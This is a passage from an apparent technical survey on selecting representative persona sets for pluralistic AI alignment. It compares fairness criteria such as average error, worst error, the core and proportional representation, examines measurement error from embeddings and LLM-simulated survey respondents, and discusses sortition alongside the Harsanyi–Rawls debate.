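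For example, Kraiczy and colleagues take a world population of 8 billion, with k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, and report a sample of roughly 9,000. Their formula gives about 16,000, since ln(3.2 × 10¹²) is about 28.8 and 2 × 0.03² is 0.0018. A sample of 9,000 corresponds to ε = 0.04. The table shows how large a group must be for the guarantee to cover it, with the same population, k and δ.

| People simulated | Margin ε | Share needed to claim one persona | Share needed to claim two |
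|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 22% | 32% |
| 9,000 | 0.04 | 14% | 24% |
| 16,000 | 0.03 | 13% | 23% |
| 144,000 | 0.01 | 11% | 21% |

With 16,000 simulated people, a group therefore needs just over a billion members to be guaranteed one of the ten personas. The number of simulated people needed depends little on the size of the population. For the United States, with about 340 million people, the same margin still requires about 14,200.

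The 4β guarantee is also loose. For a group within 20 degrees of a shared answer, it allows chosen answers up to 80 degrees away, where the reward is only 0.17. If β is 45 degrees or more, it allows any answer. The guarantee also assumes that each simulated person answers exactly as the real one would. A second theorem lowers the factor from 4 to 3, and its sample size depends on the number of dimensions in the space of viewpoints rather than on the population or k.

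Ten personas cannot guarantee anything to a group that makes up less than 10 per cent of the population, however large the sample is. To cover a group of 3 per cent, a developer could choose 50 personas and reduce ε to 0.01. This would require a pool of about 152,000 simulated people by the first formula, and every question would need 50 answers instead of ten.

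## Can one persona set satisfy several criteria?

A developer may want a persona set that has a low average error, leaves nobody far from the nearest persona, and gives no large group reason to object. Some populations have such a set, but in others no set comes close to meeting all three criteria, as Chen and colleagues show with an example of six people and three personas.

Two of the people are at position a, two are at b, one is at c and one is at d. The distance between a and b is 1, and the distance between any other pair of positions is 1,000. The pool has a persona at each position.

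| Chosen personas | Total error | Total squared error | Worst error | Can a coalition object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | No |
| a, c and d | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes, the two people at b |

The quota is two people, so the pairs at a and b can each claim a persona that fits them exactly. That leaves one persona for c and d, so the person at the other point is 1,000 from the nearest persona. This fair set has 500 times the lowest possible average error and 1,000 times the lowest possible worst error, and both ratios grow without limit as the large distances grow. Personas at a, c and d minimize both average and worst error, but the people at b could then cut their error from 1 to zero with a persona of their own, so that set is outside the α-core however large α is.

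Average error and worst error favour the same set here, but they can conflict in other cases. Suppose we replace the small group in Example A with one person at position 222, leaving 450 people at 0 and 450 at 10. Personas at 0 and 10 give a total error of 212 and a worst error of 212. Giving the lone person a persona lowers the worst error to 10 but raises the total to 4,500. Each choice is about 21 times worse than the other on one criterion. That ratio is the square root of 450, the size of each large group, so a bigger population can make it as large as we like.

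### Minimising average error among fair sets

A population often has many fair sets, and some have much lower total error than others. Chen and colleagues point out that when Greedy Capture chooses two personas, it can place both in a cluster with 60 per cent of the population and none in a cluster with the other 40 per cent. For example, 40 people might be at position 0, 30 at 100 and 30 at 101. Under the Hare quota of 50, no group can block either personas at 100 and 101 or personas at 0 and 100, but the first set has a total error of 4,000 and the second has only 30.

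The developer can therefore treat fairness as a constraint and look for the set with the lowest average error among those that satisfy it. For each candidate, Chen and colleagues calculate R, the radius of the smallest circle around the candidate that contains n/k people. They require a chosen persona within γ × R of the candidate. Any coalition that wants the candidate has a member at least R away from it. That member's nearest chosen persona is at most 1 + γ times as far away as the candidate, so the set is in the (1 + γ)-core.

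This constraint fits into a linear program that allows fractions of a persona. If the core is not empty and the pool includes every person's position, rounding the fractions gives a set with at most eight times the average error of the best set in the core. But rounding weakens the fairness guarantee from the core to the 55-core, so a coalition could have a great deal to gain and still have no valid objection.

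Individual fairness gives better guarantees. It limits each person's error to r(i), the distance within which they find n/k people. Mahabadi and Vakilian (2020), in *Individual Fairness for k-Clustering*, combined this limit with average error, using a local search that swaps a few personas at a time. Their average error is at most 84 times that of the best fair set, and nobody's error exceeds 7 × r(i). Vakilian and Yalçıner (2021), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering*, reduced these factors to about 7.081 and 3. Their method works as follows:

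1. Among the people not yet covered, find the one with the smallest r, and draw a circle of that radius around them.
2. Cover everyone whose distance from that person is at most twice their own r.
3. Repeat until everyone is covered.
4. Choose k personas with a low average error, including at least one from each circle.

The circles don't overlap and each contains at least n/k people, so there are at most k of them. Each person is within 2 × r(i) of the centre of the circle that covered them. The persona in that circle is at most r(i) from the centre, because the circle's radius is no larger than r(i). So the person is within 3 × r(i) of a persona, which gives the factor of 3. The factor of 7.081 comes from the best algorithm that Vakilian and Yalçıner could use for step 4.

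Liu, Xu and Zhang claimed factors of 4 and 2 in 2026, but their proof relies on a result that Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026), in *Individually Fair Facility Location*, show to be false unless P = NP. That result concerns a version of the problem in which each persona has a cost and the developer can choose any number. Under the same assumption, no efficient deterministic algorithm can keep the total cost within a constant factor of the best while stretching the distance limits by only a fixed factor below 3. Dabas and colleagues' algorithm stretches the limits by up to a factor of 3 and keeps the cost within 1.725 times the best. On real data, it served more than 99.8 per cent of people within the original limits and nobody beyond 1.5 times their limit, so the worst case seems to be rare.

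A developer can also set one limit for everybody. In Example A, a limit of 15 would force the developer to choose a persona for the 100 people at 30, while a limit of 20 would not. Dabas and colleagues list two algorithms for this problem. The first can have an average error slightly above three times the best and exceed the limit by a factor of 7. For the second, the average error can be 8 times the best, and the limit can be exceeded by a factor of 4. With a few hundred people and candidates, an exact solver may be able to enforce the limits exactly.

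All these factors compare a set with the best fair set, which may have a high average error. In the six-person example, individual fairness also requires personas at a and b, so the best fair total is 1,000. The factor of 7.081 therefore allows a total of up to 7,081, although an unfair set achieves 2. The constraint puts fairness ahead of average error, which leaves the people at c or d with large errors.

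### Adding a few personas

An extra persona never increases anyone's error, so a developer could choose k personas by proportional fairness and another k by average error, and the combined set would keep the advantages of both. Often a few extra personas are enough, rather than k. In the six-person example, a fourth persona gives everyone an exact fit.

Chen and colleagues tested this on KDD, the network-traffic dataset where fairness and squared error clearly conflict. Ordinary clustering and their fair method, Local Capture, differed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 on these measures. The researchers combined the personas from both methods, then removed them one at a time while keeping unfairness within 1.2 times Local Capture's level and squared error within 1.5 times that of ordinary clustering. For k up to ten, they never needed more than three extra personas.

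Some populations need many more personas. In a population of 1,000 people with ten personas, nine groups of 100 might hold neighbouring positions, with the last 100 people scattered over nine remote ones. Proportional fairness requires a persona for each of the nine groups. If the remote positions are far enough away, average error is lowest with a persona at each of them and one shared by the nine groups. Satisfying both criteria fully takes 18 personas.

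If the developer is limited to ten personas, they can choose five by each rule. A group then needs 200 people instead of 100 to have a claim, and the average error is no higher than the lowest possible with five personas. This is a reasonable compromise when the largest groups matter most and going from five to ten personas reduces the average error only slightly.

More personas also help with the stricter criterion in *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, which is based on a coalition's total distance. If coalitions must have at least twice n/k people, some set of personas always prevents any coalition from reducing its total distance by a factor of more than 5. If they must have at least three times n/k, the factor is 4. Doubling the number of personas halves the quota, so a developer can then guarantee the factor of 5 for every group that met the original quota.

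### Between average and worst error

Another approach is to use a single objective that gives large errors extra weight without ignoring small ones. Vakilian and Yalçıner work with a family of objectives that raise each error to a power p:

total = e(1)^p + e(2)^p + … + e(n)^p

As p increases from 1, the largest error comes to dominate and the objective moves from average error towards worst error.

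The table shows Example A at several values of p. The second and third columns divide the total by the population and then take the p-th root, which keeps the numbers comparable. The last column shows how many people would have to be at position 30 for the best set to include their persona.

| p | Personas at 0 and 10 | Personas at 0 and 30 | People needed at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average error) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 226 |
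| 2 (squared error) | 6.3 | 6.7 | 113 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 57 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 8.2 | 29 |
| 10 | 15.9 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Worst error | 20 | 10 | 1 |

The 100 people get their persona once p exceeds about 2.17. Above about 8.8, one person at 30 outweighs 450 people who are each 10 away from a persona, so a high p has the same weakness as worst error. In general, if p is the base-2 logarithm of the population (about 10 for 1,000 people), the best set's worst error is at most twice the lowest possible. Vakilian and Yalçıner's algorithm has an approximation factor of 16^p for the total, or 16 after taking the p-th root.

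Ordered k-median objectives offer more control. They sort people's errors from largest to smallest and give each rank its own weight. Averaging only the s worst-served people is one example. Another is a blend:

blended error = λ × worst error + (1 − λ) × average error

In Example A, the 100 people get a persona if λ is above 0.2. A single person at distance 30 would get one only if λ were above about 0.33. With λ at 0.25, a group at distance 30 needs at least 65 members. So the developer can protect a moderately small group without also protecting a single person at the same distance, though someone much farther away could still get a persona.

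None of these compromises helps the two groups of five in Example B, because average error, worst error and everything between them give each of the two distant loners a persona. A power below 1 would reverse the choice. With p = 0.2, a loner's error of 999 counts as only about 4, less than the combined errors of five people who are each 1 away. But the same power would make Example A worse, because the group at 30 would need 392 members. A developer who wants proportional fairness has to add it as a separate constraint, because it does not lie on the scale between average and worst error.

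### Distance to every persona

The conflict becomes much milder if the objective counts every chosen persona instead of only the nearest. Jerrett and Anshelevich minimise:

total distance = the sum of d(i, c) over all people i and all chosen personas c

This objective suits a panel whose members have equal votes, because every persona affects a result that is supposed to represent everyone. It does not suit a menu, where a user needs only one good option. If the other five personas suit other people, that user is no worse off, but the objective would still count those five against the set.

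Minimising total distance is easy, since the developer can score each candidate separately and take the k best. But minimising it alone can be very unfair. In one of Jerrett and Anshelevich's examples, 51 per cent of people are at position 0 and 49 per cent are at 1. With 100 people and ten personas, each persona at 0 adds 49 to the total and each one at 1 adds 51. The lowest total is 490, with all ten personas at 0. A panel split evenly between the two positions represents the minority as well, and its total is 500, only 2 per cent higher.

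Outliers also cause less trouble under this objective, because a persona for an outlier is close to one person but far from everyone else, so it is unlikely to be chosen. In the six-person example, a persona at a or b adds 2,002 to the total, while one at c or d adds 5,000. If each person is a candidate, two personas at a and one at b have the lowest total, 6,006, and are also proportionally fair. The set with the lowest average error (a, c and d) has a total of 12,002.

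Jerrett and Anshelevich prove that when the candidates are the people themselves, some set always satisfies a version of Proportionally Representative Fairness (PRF) and has a total distance at most twice the lowest possible. Under this version, any group of ℓ quotas is entitled to ℓ personas, each no farther from some member than the group's two most distant members are from each other.

To find such a set, the algorithm repeatedly takes the n/k remaining people who are closest together and chooses the person x among them with the smallest total distance to the personas in the optimal set, meaning the set with the lowest total distance to everyone. By the triangle inequality, anyone's distance to x is at most their distance to a persona o in the optimal set plus the distance from o to x. Averaging this bound over every o, then summing over all people and all chosen personas, gives two terms.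 The first equals the lowest total, and the second is no larger because x is at least as close to the optimal set as the others in its group are. The chosen set's total is therefore at most twice the lowest. Finding the closest n/k people can be NP-hard, but an efficient version achieves the same factor of 2 if the personas that groups are entitled to may be twice as far away.

No method that satisfies PRF can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose ten people are at a central position and ten are at each of nine outer positions, which are 1 from the centre and 2 from each other. If all ten personas are at the centre, the distances between every person and every persona add up to 900. PRF requires one persona at each position, which raises the total to 1,620, or 1.8 times as much. With more outer positions, the ratio approaches 2.

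### Preventing over-representation

PRF still allows a tiny group to have too many personas. Jerrett and Anshelevich describe three large groups arranged around three people at the centre. With 300 people and three personas, each large group has 99 members, one short of the Hare quota of 100. PRF then permits all three personas to be at the centre, where there are only three people. With the Droop quota, any large group could object to this under the core, but neither quota limits how many personas a small group can have once every large group has one.

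Their test for crowded personas described earlier, the No Over-Representation Property (NORP), sets that limit. NORP would allow three personas at the centre only if more than 200 people held that same position, and only three people do.

An efficient algorithm satisfies both PRF and NORP with at most four times the lowest total distance:

1. Grow a circle around every person at the same speed.
2. When a circle contains n/k uncovered people, choose the person at its centre and cover the nearest n/k of them, including that person.
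3. Stop growing the circles of covered people, who can no longer become personas.
4. When everyone is covered, replace the last persona with the member of its group who is closest to the cheapest set.

Step 3 keeps personas from crowding together and is the main difference from Greedy Capture. Step 4 matters because the last group consists of whoever is left, and an outlier at its centre could raise the total distance without limit.

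The developer can lower the factor by relaxing PRF. If the personas that a group is entitled to may be α times farther away, the factor becomes 2 + 2/α. It is 4 when α is 1, 3 when α is 2 and 2.5 when α is 4. NORP still holds in full.

In the six-person example, NORP does not allow two personas at a, because it requires more than two people at any position with two personas. Among sets that satisfy both conditions, those with the lowest total distance have personas at a, b and either c or d. Their total distance is 9,004, about 1.5 times the lowest possible without the conditions. In some cases, no set satisfies both NORP and mPJR, a stricter condition related to PRF. Because mPJR+ implies mPJR, the same is true of NORP and mPJR+.

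A factor of 2 or 4 is a weak guarantee for this objective. By the triangle inequality, a panel drawn at random has an expected total distance of at most twice the lowest. In the example with 51 and 49 per cent, even the worst panel has a total of 510, which is 4 per cent above the lowest, so neither factor rules out any panel. PRF and NORP provide most of the useful guarantee, and the factors mainly show that satisfying them need not produce a panel far from everyone. Minimising total distance also favours central personas. That makes sense for a jury of reward models whose joint decision affects everyone, but a panel that estimates public opinion needs people with extreme views in the right proportion.

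A lottery used to choose a panel may also have to give everyone the same chance of selection. Ebadian and Micha proved that no such lottery can guarantee a core factor below 2 for every panel it might draw. Cookson and colleagues achieve a factor of 2 without a lottery, but their proof does not seem to extend to such lotteries, and whether one can achieve 2 remains open.

### The criteria compared

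The factors in this table are for general distances and, except where noted, efficient algorithms. The number of listed groups is m.

| Criterion | Protects | Can fail | Best known factor | Needs group labels | Sensitivity to outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | The population as a whole | Small groups at moderate distances, or large groups when others are very far away | 1.736 | No | High if distances have no upper limit |
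| Worst error | The worst-served person | Large groups with smaller errors | 2 | No | Very high |
| Worst-group error | Every listed group | Unlisted groups | 3 + ε, but slow for large k; otherwise proportional to log m / log log m | Yes | Low for large groups, high for small ones |
| Core | Groups that meet the quota and want the same persona | Groups below the quota | 2.414 | No | Low |
| mPJR+ | Large groups' claims to several personas | Groups below the quota | Always achievable exactly | No | Low |
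| Average error with individual fairness | Each person, relative to their n/k nearest people | Small outlying groups | 7.081 for average error and 3 for the distance limits | No | Low, though outliers can get spare personas |
| Errors raised to a power p above 1 | Badly served people, increasingly as p rises | Large groups with small errors | 16, after taking the p-th root | No | Higher than for average error |
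| Total distance with PRF and NORP | Large groups on a panel, without crowding | Groups below the quota, and users of a menu | 4 | No | Low |

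## Do the guarantees hold when preferences are measured badly?

All these guarantees apply to the distances a developer records, which may not reflect people's real preferences. The distances come from survey answers, written opinions or simulated people, and any of these sources can be inaccurate. How much harm an error does depends on the criterion.

Suppose person i's recorded distance from any persona is wrong by at most η(i). If the developer finds the set with the lowest recorded average error, then:

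true average error ≤ lowest possible average error + 2 × the mean of η(i)

The factor of 2 arises because poor records can make the chosen set look better than it is and the best set look worse. The same argument works for worst error, but with the largest η(i) instead of the mean. If the records are perfect for 999 people and wrong by 50 for one person, the average error can be at most 0.1 above its lowest possible value, but the worst error can be up to 100 above. For worst-group error, the bound depends on the mean η within the worst-measured group, so a small group with poor records can determine it.

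If a few records are worthless, the core guarantee still holds for somewhat larger groups. Suppose 30 people's records are meaningless, everyone else's are exact, and the quota is 100. If a set is in the core according to the records, no real group of 130 can block it, because at least 100 of its members would have accurate records and would already block the set according to those records. Small errors in everyone's records are harder to deal with. Suppose a group is 2 away from its nearest chosen persona and an unchosen persona fits it exactly. If the records put the unchosen persona 1 away, the group appears to gain by a factor of 2 when the true factor is unlimited.

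Farthest-first traversal, the simple algorithm for worst error, is especially sensitive to measurement errors because it looks for extreme records. According to *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021), its usual guarantee can become poor when each comparison of distances has some chance of being wrong. The paper's remedy starts with a random sample, which must be larger when the smallest cluster in the best solution is smaller, so small groups increase the work required.

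### Similar words, opposite views

If the distances come from text, people who disagree can appear close together because they use the same words. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives the example of a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing two words reverses its meaning. A standard embedding model rated the original more similar to this reversal (0.87) than to a differently worded statement of the original view (0.82).

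Suppose a developer chooses two personas for 1,000 people, of whom 600 support a policy and 400 oppose it. Half of each side writes bluntly and half writes formally. In the embedding, the two opinions are 1 apart and the two styles are 2 apart, and the pool has a persona for each combination. Average error is lowest with a blunt supporter and a formal supporter, for a total recorded error of 400. Choosing one persona from each side would give everyone a persona who shares their opinion, but the total recorded error would be at least 500.

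The other criteria do not detect the mistake. The pair of supporters has a recorded worst error of 1, and no other pair does better. Under the Droop quota, a coalition needs 334 people to object, so the 400 opponents should be able to. But the embedding splits them into two groups of 200, each too small to object.

Blair and colleagues measured how often embeddings make this kind of mistake. They took 875 opinions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice, once with the same view in new words and once with the opposite view in similar words. An embedding passed if it placed the original closer to the version with the same view. They also tested whether embeddings could predict which of two statements a real person preferred, using 11 data sets from online discussions and surveys. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either test. Finally, they retrained the embeddings on synthetic examples like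 GPT-4o's rewrites.

| Embedding model | Real preferences, before | Real preferences, after | Rewritten opinions, before | Rewritten opinions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The improvement on real preferences is small, probably because people who agree often use similar words anyway. Votes on the same topic help more. Blair and colleagues used these votes to learn which 20 directions in the sentence-T5-XL embedding best predict agreement, and ignored the rest, which raised accuracy on real preferences to 77.6 per cent. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to beat the retrained model.

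Even 77.6 per cent accuracy is too low for a simple fairness check. Suppose a developer chooses five personas for 1,000 people, so the Hare quota is 200. If 22.4 per cent of comparisons are wrong, an unchosen persona that nobody prefers to the chosen five will appear to have about 224 supporters, enough to block the set and make it wrongly fail the check. The developer can correct the count by subtracting 224 and dividing by 0.552, but only if the errors are spread evenly across people and opinions.

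These tests compare two statements for the same person. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not show whether absolute distances are accurate, so a distance of 2 might represent a mild preference for one person and a strong one for another. Checking the exact core requires only each person's own ranking of the personas. Average, worst and worst-group error all compare distances across people, so they also require a common scale.

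Better embeddings also improved clusters only slightly. Blair and colleagues grouped participants in three discussions on the Remesh platform by what they had written, then looked at their votes. With the standard embedding, people agreed with comments from their own cluster 5.6 percentage points more often than with other comments. With the retrained embedding, the difference was 6.7 points.

### When simulated people become too similar

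A developer who replaces survey respondents with simulated people may lose much of the variety in the population. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight language models answered a 44-question personality test as each persona, and the researchers compared these answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

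Coverage is the share of real people who had at least one simulated person within a neighbourhood drawn around their answers. It ranged from 6 to 80 per cent, and increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised it only slowly. In seven of the eight models, the simulated people also differed from their neighbours in fewer independent ways than real people did. The estimated number of these ways, called the local dimension, was 14.4 for the humans and between 4.6 and 7.3 for those seven models. It was 22.3 for the eighth model, but that model's coverage was only 6 per cent, so most of its variety lay outside the human range.

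The personas came from random combinations of attributes, not from the 2,058 people, so even a perfect simulator might not have covered all of those people. But when Qwen3-32B answered as the people themselves, its answers still formed separate clusters, while the human answers were spread evenly. Most of the models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues did not test GPT, Claude or Gemini.

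The models that followed their assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them. Their high-trait and low-trait personas differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations, whereas the top and bottom thirds of a human population would differ by about 4 on the same measure if the trait follows a bell curve. Xiao and colleagues instead compare the models with typical human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is too harsh because people selected for high and low levels of a trait naturally differ more than demographic groups do.

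Adding more detail to a persona may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. In one large model, the average distance between the personas' internal representations fell from 14.38 to below 6. The paper also tested whether groups that disagree in real life still disagree when simulated, and found weak or negative correlations, including −0.37 for GPT-4o's judgements of how likeable websites are.

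The harm comes from a simulator moving some people proportionally further towards the centre than others. If it moved everyone by the same proportion, all the distances would shrink equally and the selection would not change. In Example A, minimising the worst error normally gives the 100 people at position 30 a persona. If the simulator places them at 15, they appear to be only 5 away from the persona at 10. Minimising either worst error or worst-group error then selects personas at 0 and 10, although these people are actually 20 away from the nearest one.

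Exaggeration can also do harm. Suppose the simulator places the 100 people at 60 and creates a persona for them there. They now appear to be 50 away from the nearest large group, so choosing by average error keeps the persona at 60 and drops one large group's persona. But the real people are at 30, which is closer to 10 than to 60, so they gain nothing from the persona made for them, and 450 other people are worse off.

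### Whom do simulations misrepresent?

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with the later answers of the people they imitated. The study used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, and selected 500 people for each of two tasks, predicting answers to the panel's recurring questions and predicting answers to one-off surveys. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each received either background facts alone or those facts with a written profile of the person. In two further versions, they also received relevant past answers, found by shared words or by similar meaning.

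GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of answers to the recurring questions when given no information about the person, and the best digital persona matched 53.6 per cent. Accuracy was similar across genders, age groups and types of household, usually within 3 per cent of the overall rate. It varied much more with people's answers. The personas were most accurate for people who gave common answers to questions on which most people agreed, and least accurate for people who gave rare answers to divisive questions. Some of this is unavoidable, because when the answer is uncertain, predicting the common one is right most often.

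The simulation would therefore look fair in a demographic check, even though it failed people with unusual preferences. Jia and colleagues also grouped the real and simulated people by their answers and compared the groupings. The adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0 and 0.13 for the recurring questions and between 0.04 and 0.32 for the one-off surveys. A selection rule applied to the simulated data would therefore mostly find preference groups that don't match the real ones.

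Measurement errors matter for the core because the core depends on counting a group's members. Suppose 120 of 1,000 people share an unusual view and a developer chooses ten personas, so the group exceeds the quota of 100. If the simulator wrongly assigns the majority's view to 40 per cent of the group, only 72 members are counted and the group loses its claim to a persona.

Other studies do find differences in accuracy between demographic or political groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that a measure of agreement between simulated and real answers was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, though it describes this as only suggestive because the subgroup was small. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The Dutch study did not compare accuracy by income, education or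 politics, so these results do not contradict it.

A simulation can reverse the difference between two groups. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), six of 11 models portrayed Americans of Mexican origin as less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. Real respondents showed the opposite pattern. Choosing personas separately for each group would not correct this, because the developer would be basing each choice on the wrong opinions.

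There is less evidence about marginalised groups than the size of the literature suggests. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers available before December 2024 on whether language models represent demographic groups. Of these, 29 per cent concluded that the models were representative, 34 per cent that they were partly representative, and 32 per cent that they were not. Only 22 per cent included any gender group other than men and women, and 35 per cent included a broad range of racial groups.

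The papers that the review counted as favourable, which included any whose method for reducing bias worked, were also less thorough. Thirty per cent of them reported no results by group, compared with 10 per cent of the unfavourable ones. Among papers that studied race, 47 per cent of the favourable ones did not say which racial groups they included, compared with 9 per cent of the unfavourable ones. A developer therefore cannot rely on a favourable overall result as evidence about a small or marginalised group, although these figures do not show that the favourable conclusions are wrong.

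### Small groups in small samples

Even perfect measurements cannot help people who are missing from the data. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, the chance that a random sample of n people contains at least ten of its members is:

1 − the sum, for j from 0 to 9, of C(n, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

| People sampled | Expected members | Chance of none | Chance of at least ten |
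|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 60.5% | About 1 in 14 billion |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 5,000 | 50 | Practically zero | Over 99.99% |

The first two sizes match the 50 pupils and 500 Americans in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. A developer would need to sample about 1,570 people for a 95 per cent chance of including at least ten members of the group. If members respond half as often as everyone else, the chance of finding at least ten among 500 respondents falls from 3.1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

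Worst error is supposed to protect groups of any size, but it can protect a group only if the sample includes at least one member. A sample of 50 people will usually miss a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Under average error, such a group has the right weight on average across samples, but in any one sample of 50 its weight is either zero or at least 2 per cent. Worst-group error depends on the average error within each group, which is very uncertain when the sample includes only five members.

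Under the core, a 1 per cent group has no claim unless the developer chooses about 100 personas, so a sample that misses the group changes little. But a larger group can lose its claim through sampling. Suppose a group makes up 11 per cent of the population and the developer chooses ten personas using a random sample of 500 people. The group would average 55 members in such a sample, above the quota of 50, but it has roughly a 22 per cent chance of having fewer than 50.

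A developer can recruit extra members of a small group and give each less weight, so that the group keeps its true share. This provides enough data without distorting average error or the core. It does not help preference groups that the developer cannot identify before the survey.

### Choosing at random

A lottery doesn't require measuring distances, because the developer draws k people at random and makes a persona from each. Ebadian and Micha prove in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that this method nearly satisfies the core in expectation. For any alternative panel, the group of people who would be more than four times closer to it than to the drawn one is, averaged over draws, too small to claim it. This holds whether people care about only their nearest representative or about several.

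If only the nearest persona matters, a shorter version of the argument gives a factor of 2. Take any unchosen persona c, and rank everyone by their distance from it, nearest first. If the lottery draws person j or anyone ranked above j, that representative is at most twice as far from j as c is, by the triangle inequality. So j can gain by a factor of more than 2 only if the lottery draws none of the first j people. Adding up these probabilities for everyone gives:

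expected number of people who gain by a factor of more than 2 ≤ (n − k) / (k + 1)

With 1,000 people and ten personas, this is 90, below the quota of 100. The calculation assumes that distances exist, but the developer does not need to know them. The lower limit of 2 for lotteries that give everyone the same chance applies even in expectation.

The average can look fair because it combines draws in which a group has no complaint with draws in which it has no representative. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people have identical preferences, far from everyone else's. The lottery selects none of them about 35 per cent of the time, and only then could they object, all 100 of them. The expected number of objectors is therefore 35, well below the quota, but that doesn't help the group if the developer draws once and keeps the result. The risk averages out if the developer draws a new panel for every question.

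Drawing more people reduces the risk of missing a group. To keep that risk to at most 1 per cent in a large population, a developer needs 44 personas for a group with 10 per cent of the population and 459 for a group with 1 per cent. In tests on two sets of demographic data, Ebadian and Micha found that a plain lottery often had no finite core factor when people formed tight groups and only a few representatives mattered to each person. When people were more evenly spread, the lottery was almost in the core. A lottery also cannot include people missing from the list it draws from, or correct a persona that imitates its person badly.

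Rough distances can still improve a lottery. Ebadian and Micha's alternative, Fair Greedy Capture, would divide these 1,000 people into ten clusters of 100 and draw one person at random from each. If the distances are accurate, the isolated group of 100 forms its own cluster and always gets a persona. If the distances are meaningless and the group is spread evenly across the clusters, the chance of missing it is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, which is about the same as in a plain lottery. No other division into ten equal clusters gives a higher chance of missing the group, and each person still has a 1 per cent chance of selection however bad the distances are.

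## Which criterion should pluralistic alignment adopt?

Even with perfect measurements, the criteria would lead to different personas because they rest on different views of what people are owed. Minimising average error treats everyone's error as equally important. Minimising worst error gives priority to the worst-served person, and proportional fairness gives each group a claim that depends on its size. Economists and philosophers debated similar principles long before anyone applied them to AI.

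### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, proposes testing moral rules by asking which society people would prefer if they had an equal chance of ending up in any position in it. A rational person would then choose the society with the highest average utility, where utility measures how well a person's preferences are satisfied.

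Harsanyi also reaches this result from axioms. He assumes that individuals and the person making the moral judgement all have consistent preferences about risky choices. He also assumes that an option is morally better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The person judging must then rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and the weights are equal if that person treats people alike.

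In Example A, where 450 people are at position 0, 450 at 10 and 100 at 30, Harsanyi's test is a choice between two gambles. Personas at 0 and 10 give a 10 per cent chance of an error of 20, so the expected error is 2. Personas at 0 and 30 give a 45 per cent chance of an error of 10, so the expected error is 4.5. The first gamble is better if harm is proportional to the size of the error.

But Harsanyi's arguments are about utility, and distance is only a proxy for it. If a distance of 20 is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a distance of 10, the second gamble is better and the small group should get its persona. That could well be the case, since a persona at a distance of 10 might be irritating while one at 20 is useless. The arguments therefore support minimising average harm, and a developer who minimises average distance assumes that every extra unit of distance does the same harm.

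Harsanyi's way of measuring utility suggests how to check this assumption. He infers how much people want something from the risks they would take to get it. A developer could offer users a choice between a persona with an error of 10 and a gamble that gives them either a perfect persona or one with an error of 20. If the highest chance of the worse persona they would accept is 15 per cent, the larger error is about 6.7 times as harmful as the smaller one.

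Averaging also requires comparing one person's harm with another's. Harsanyi bases such comparisons on the assumption that people have similar psychological reactions once we allow for differences such as taste and education. He concedes that no observation can test this assumption directly, but replies that people have to make these comparisons anyway. For example, when a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, somebody must judge who needs it most. This is a fair reply, though the exact core does not require such comparisons.

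### Priority to the worst off

The philosopher John Rawls objected that maximising average utility guarantees nothing to any particular person. In his "original position", people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls argued that they would use the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives his three conditions for using this rule:

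- people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities;
- the outcome that maximin guarantees is acceptable, and they care relatively little about gaining more;
- the alternatives could lead to outcomes they could not accept.

Rawls later said that the first condition matters much less than the other two.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the second patient gets the drug because they are worse off. The rule puts even a trivial interest of the worst-off person above the most important interests of everyone else.

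Minimising the worst error has the same effect when choosing personas. It would give the last place to a persona that reduces one user's error from 50 to 49, even if another persona would reduce the errors of 450 people from 10 to zero.

Rawls's defenders reply that maximin is irrational in most situations but not in the original position, where people make a single irrevocable choice that affects their basic liberties. Even people who enjoy gambling would refuse to risk their freedom of conscience for a chance of more income. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) also separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and offers reasons for the first that don't depend on the second.

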